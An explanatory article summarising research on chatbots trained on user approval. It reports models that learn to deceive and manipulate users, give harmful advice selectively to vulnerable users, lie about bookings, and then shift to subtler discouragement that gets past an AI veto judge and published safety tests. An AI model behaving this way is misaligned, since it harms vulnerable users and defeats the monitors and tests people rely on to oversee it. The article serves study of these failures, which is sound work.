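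The researchers also gave a trained model a private scratchpad and read its reasoning. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when it planned to deceive them. If the reasoning is accurate, the model wasn't consciously pursuing thumbs-up ratings, which fits Turner's picture of training better than the idea that the model seeks reward. But the scratchpad is weak evidence, because models' written reasoning often misrepresents how they reach their answers. The advice would have been just as harmful to users even if the model meant well.

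### A vulnerable 2 per cent

Most people who talk to a therapist don't want encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users, the vulnerable ones, would reward harmful advice. Short descriptions gave the chatbot clues about each user, for instance by implying that the user was gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them and give harmful advice only to them. The result held when the vulnerable users weren't described as gullible.

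An invented example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose 70 per cent of ordinary users approve of cautious advice and 10 per cent approve of encouragement, while for vulnerable users the figures are 40 and 90 per cent.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.116 |
| Advise everyone to be cautious | 0.694 |
| Encourage only the vulnerable | 0.704 |

If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, it would do best by being cautious with everyone. If it can, targeting vulnerable users raises its average rating by 0.01. The company would hardly notice this increase, but training can still reinforce the targeting, because encouragement scores 50 percentage points higher than caution among vulnerable users.

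Users' ratings are in one respect more dangerous than those of paid annotators, because users reveal a good deal about themselves just by asking for help. A chatbot trained on their ratings can therefore learn tricks that depend on who the user is. It usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so from annotators' ratings it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

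Standard tests may also miss the problem. The models that had learned to manipulate everyone often scored no worse than the original model on published tests for flattery and toxic language. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the remaining differences in score disappeared, because a test triggers the behaviour only if it includes the kind of user the model has learned to manipulate.

### Training against manipulation

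Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in examples from existing safety datasets. In the therapy conversations, this had little effect on the harmful behaviour even when such examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the published tests, so developers relying on those tests might have thought they had solved the problem.

The second remedy used another language model to veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings it hadn't made, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The second model was less likely to veto this, and a user would have found it harder to detect than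 a missing ticket.

Demski's argument predicts this kind of failure. With the veto, a reply succeeds in training if it pleases the user and gets past the judge, and the chatbot learned replies that did both. The vetoes still reduced harm in several settings, and the argument shows only that feedback can't penalise what neither the user nor the judge notices. The penalty for the recommenders instead gave credit for serving preferences that the recommender had not shaped, but it depended on knowing those preferences or having a good model of them.

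### Approval, beliefs and values

People often discuss three claims about these systems together: that they win approval by pleasing people, that they change what people believe, and that they change what people value because this makes later approval easier to get. The first has the strongest evidence. The chatbot experiments show it in simulation, and Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies that found language models telling people what they want to hear, though it is unclear how much of this comes from training on human ratings. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

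*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises three experiments on people that also provide evidence for the second claim. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person. Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

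These experiments show that AI systems can change people's minds, but not that training on approval makes them do so, because the researchers gave the models a position to argue for. Costello's result even suggests the opposite, since the AI changed people's beliefs by disagreeing with them. A chatbot maximising only short-term approval might have agreed with the conspiracy theories and left the beliefs as they were.

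The argument about moving evaluators depends on the third claim. The recommender simulation demonstrates it, but only for simulated users whose preferences follow a rule that the researchers chose. The chatbot experiments don't test it. Nearly all their results come from conversations of one or two steps, and when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce significantly more harm. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve.

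A test with real people would need to follow them long enough to see their values change, and to compare two assistants that differ only in how they were rewarded. Developers could train one on the approval each reply receives and the other on approval over the following months. If the second changed people's values more, and those changes made people easier to please, that would be good evidence for the third claim. If both changed people equally, the change would more likely be a side effect of pleasing them. The experiment would be expensive and hard to justify to the people whose values it might change.
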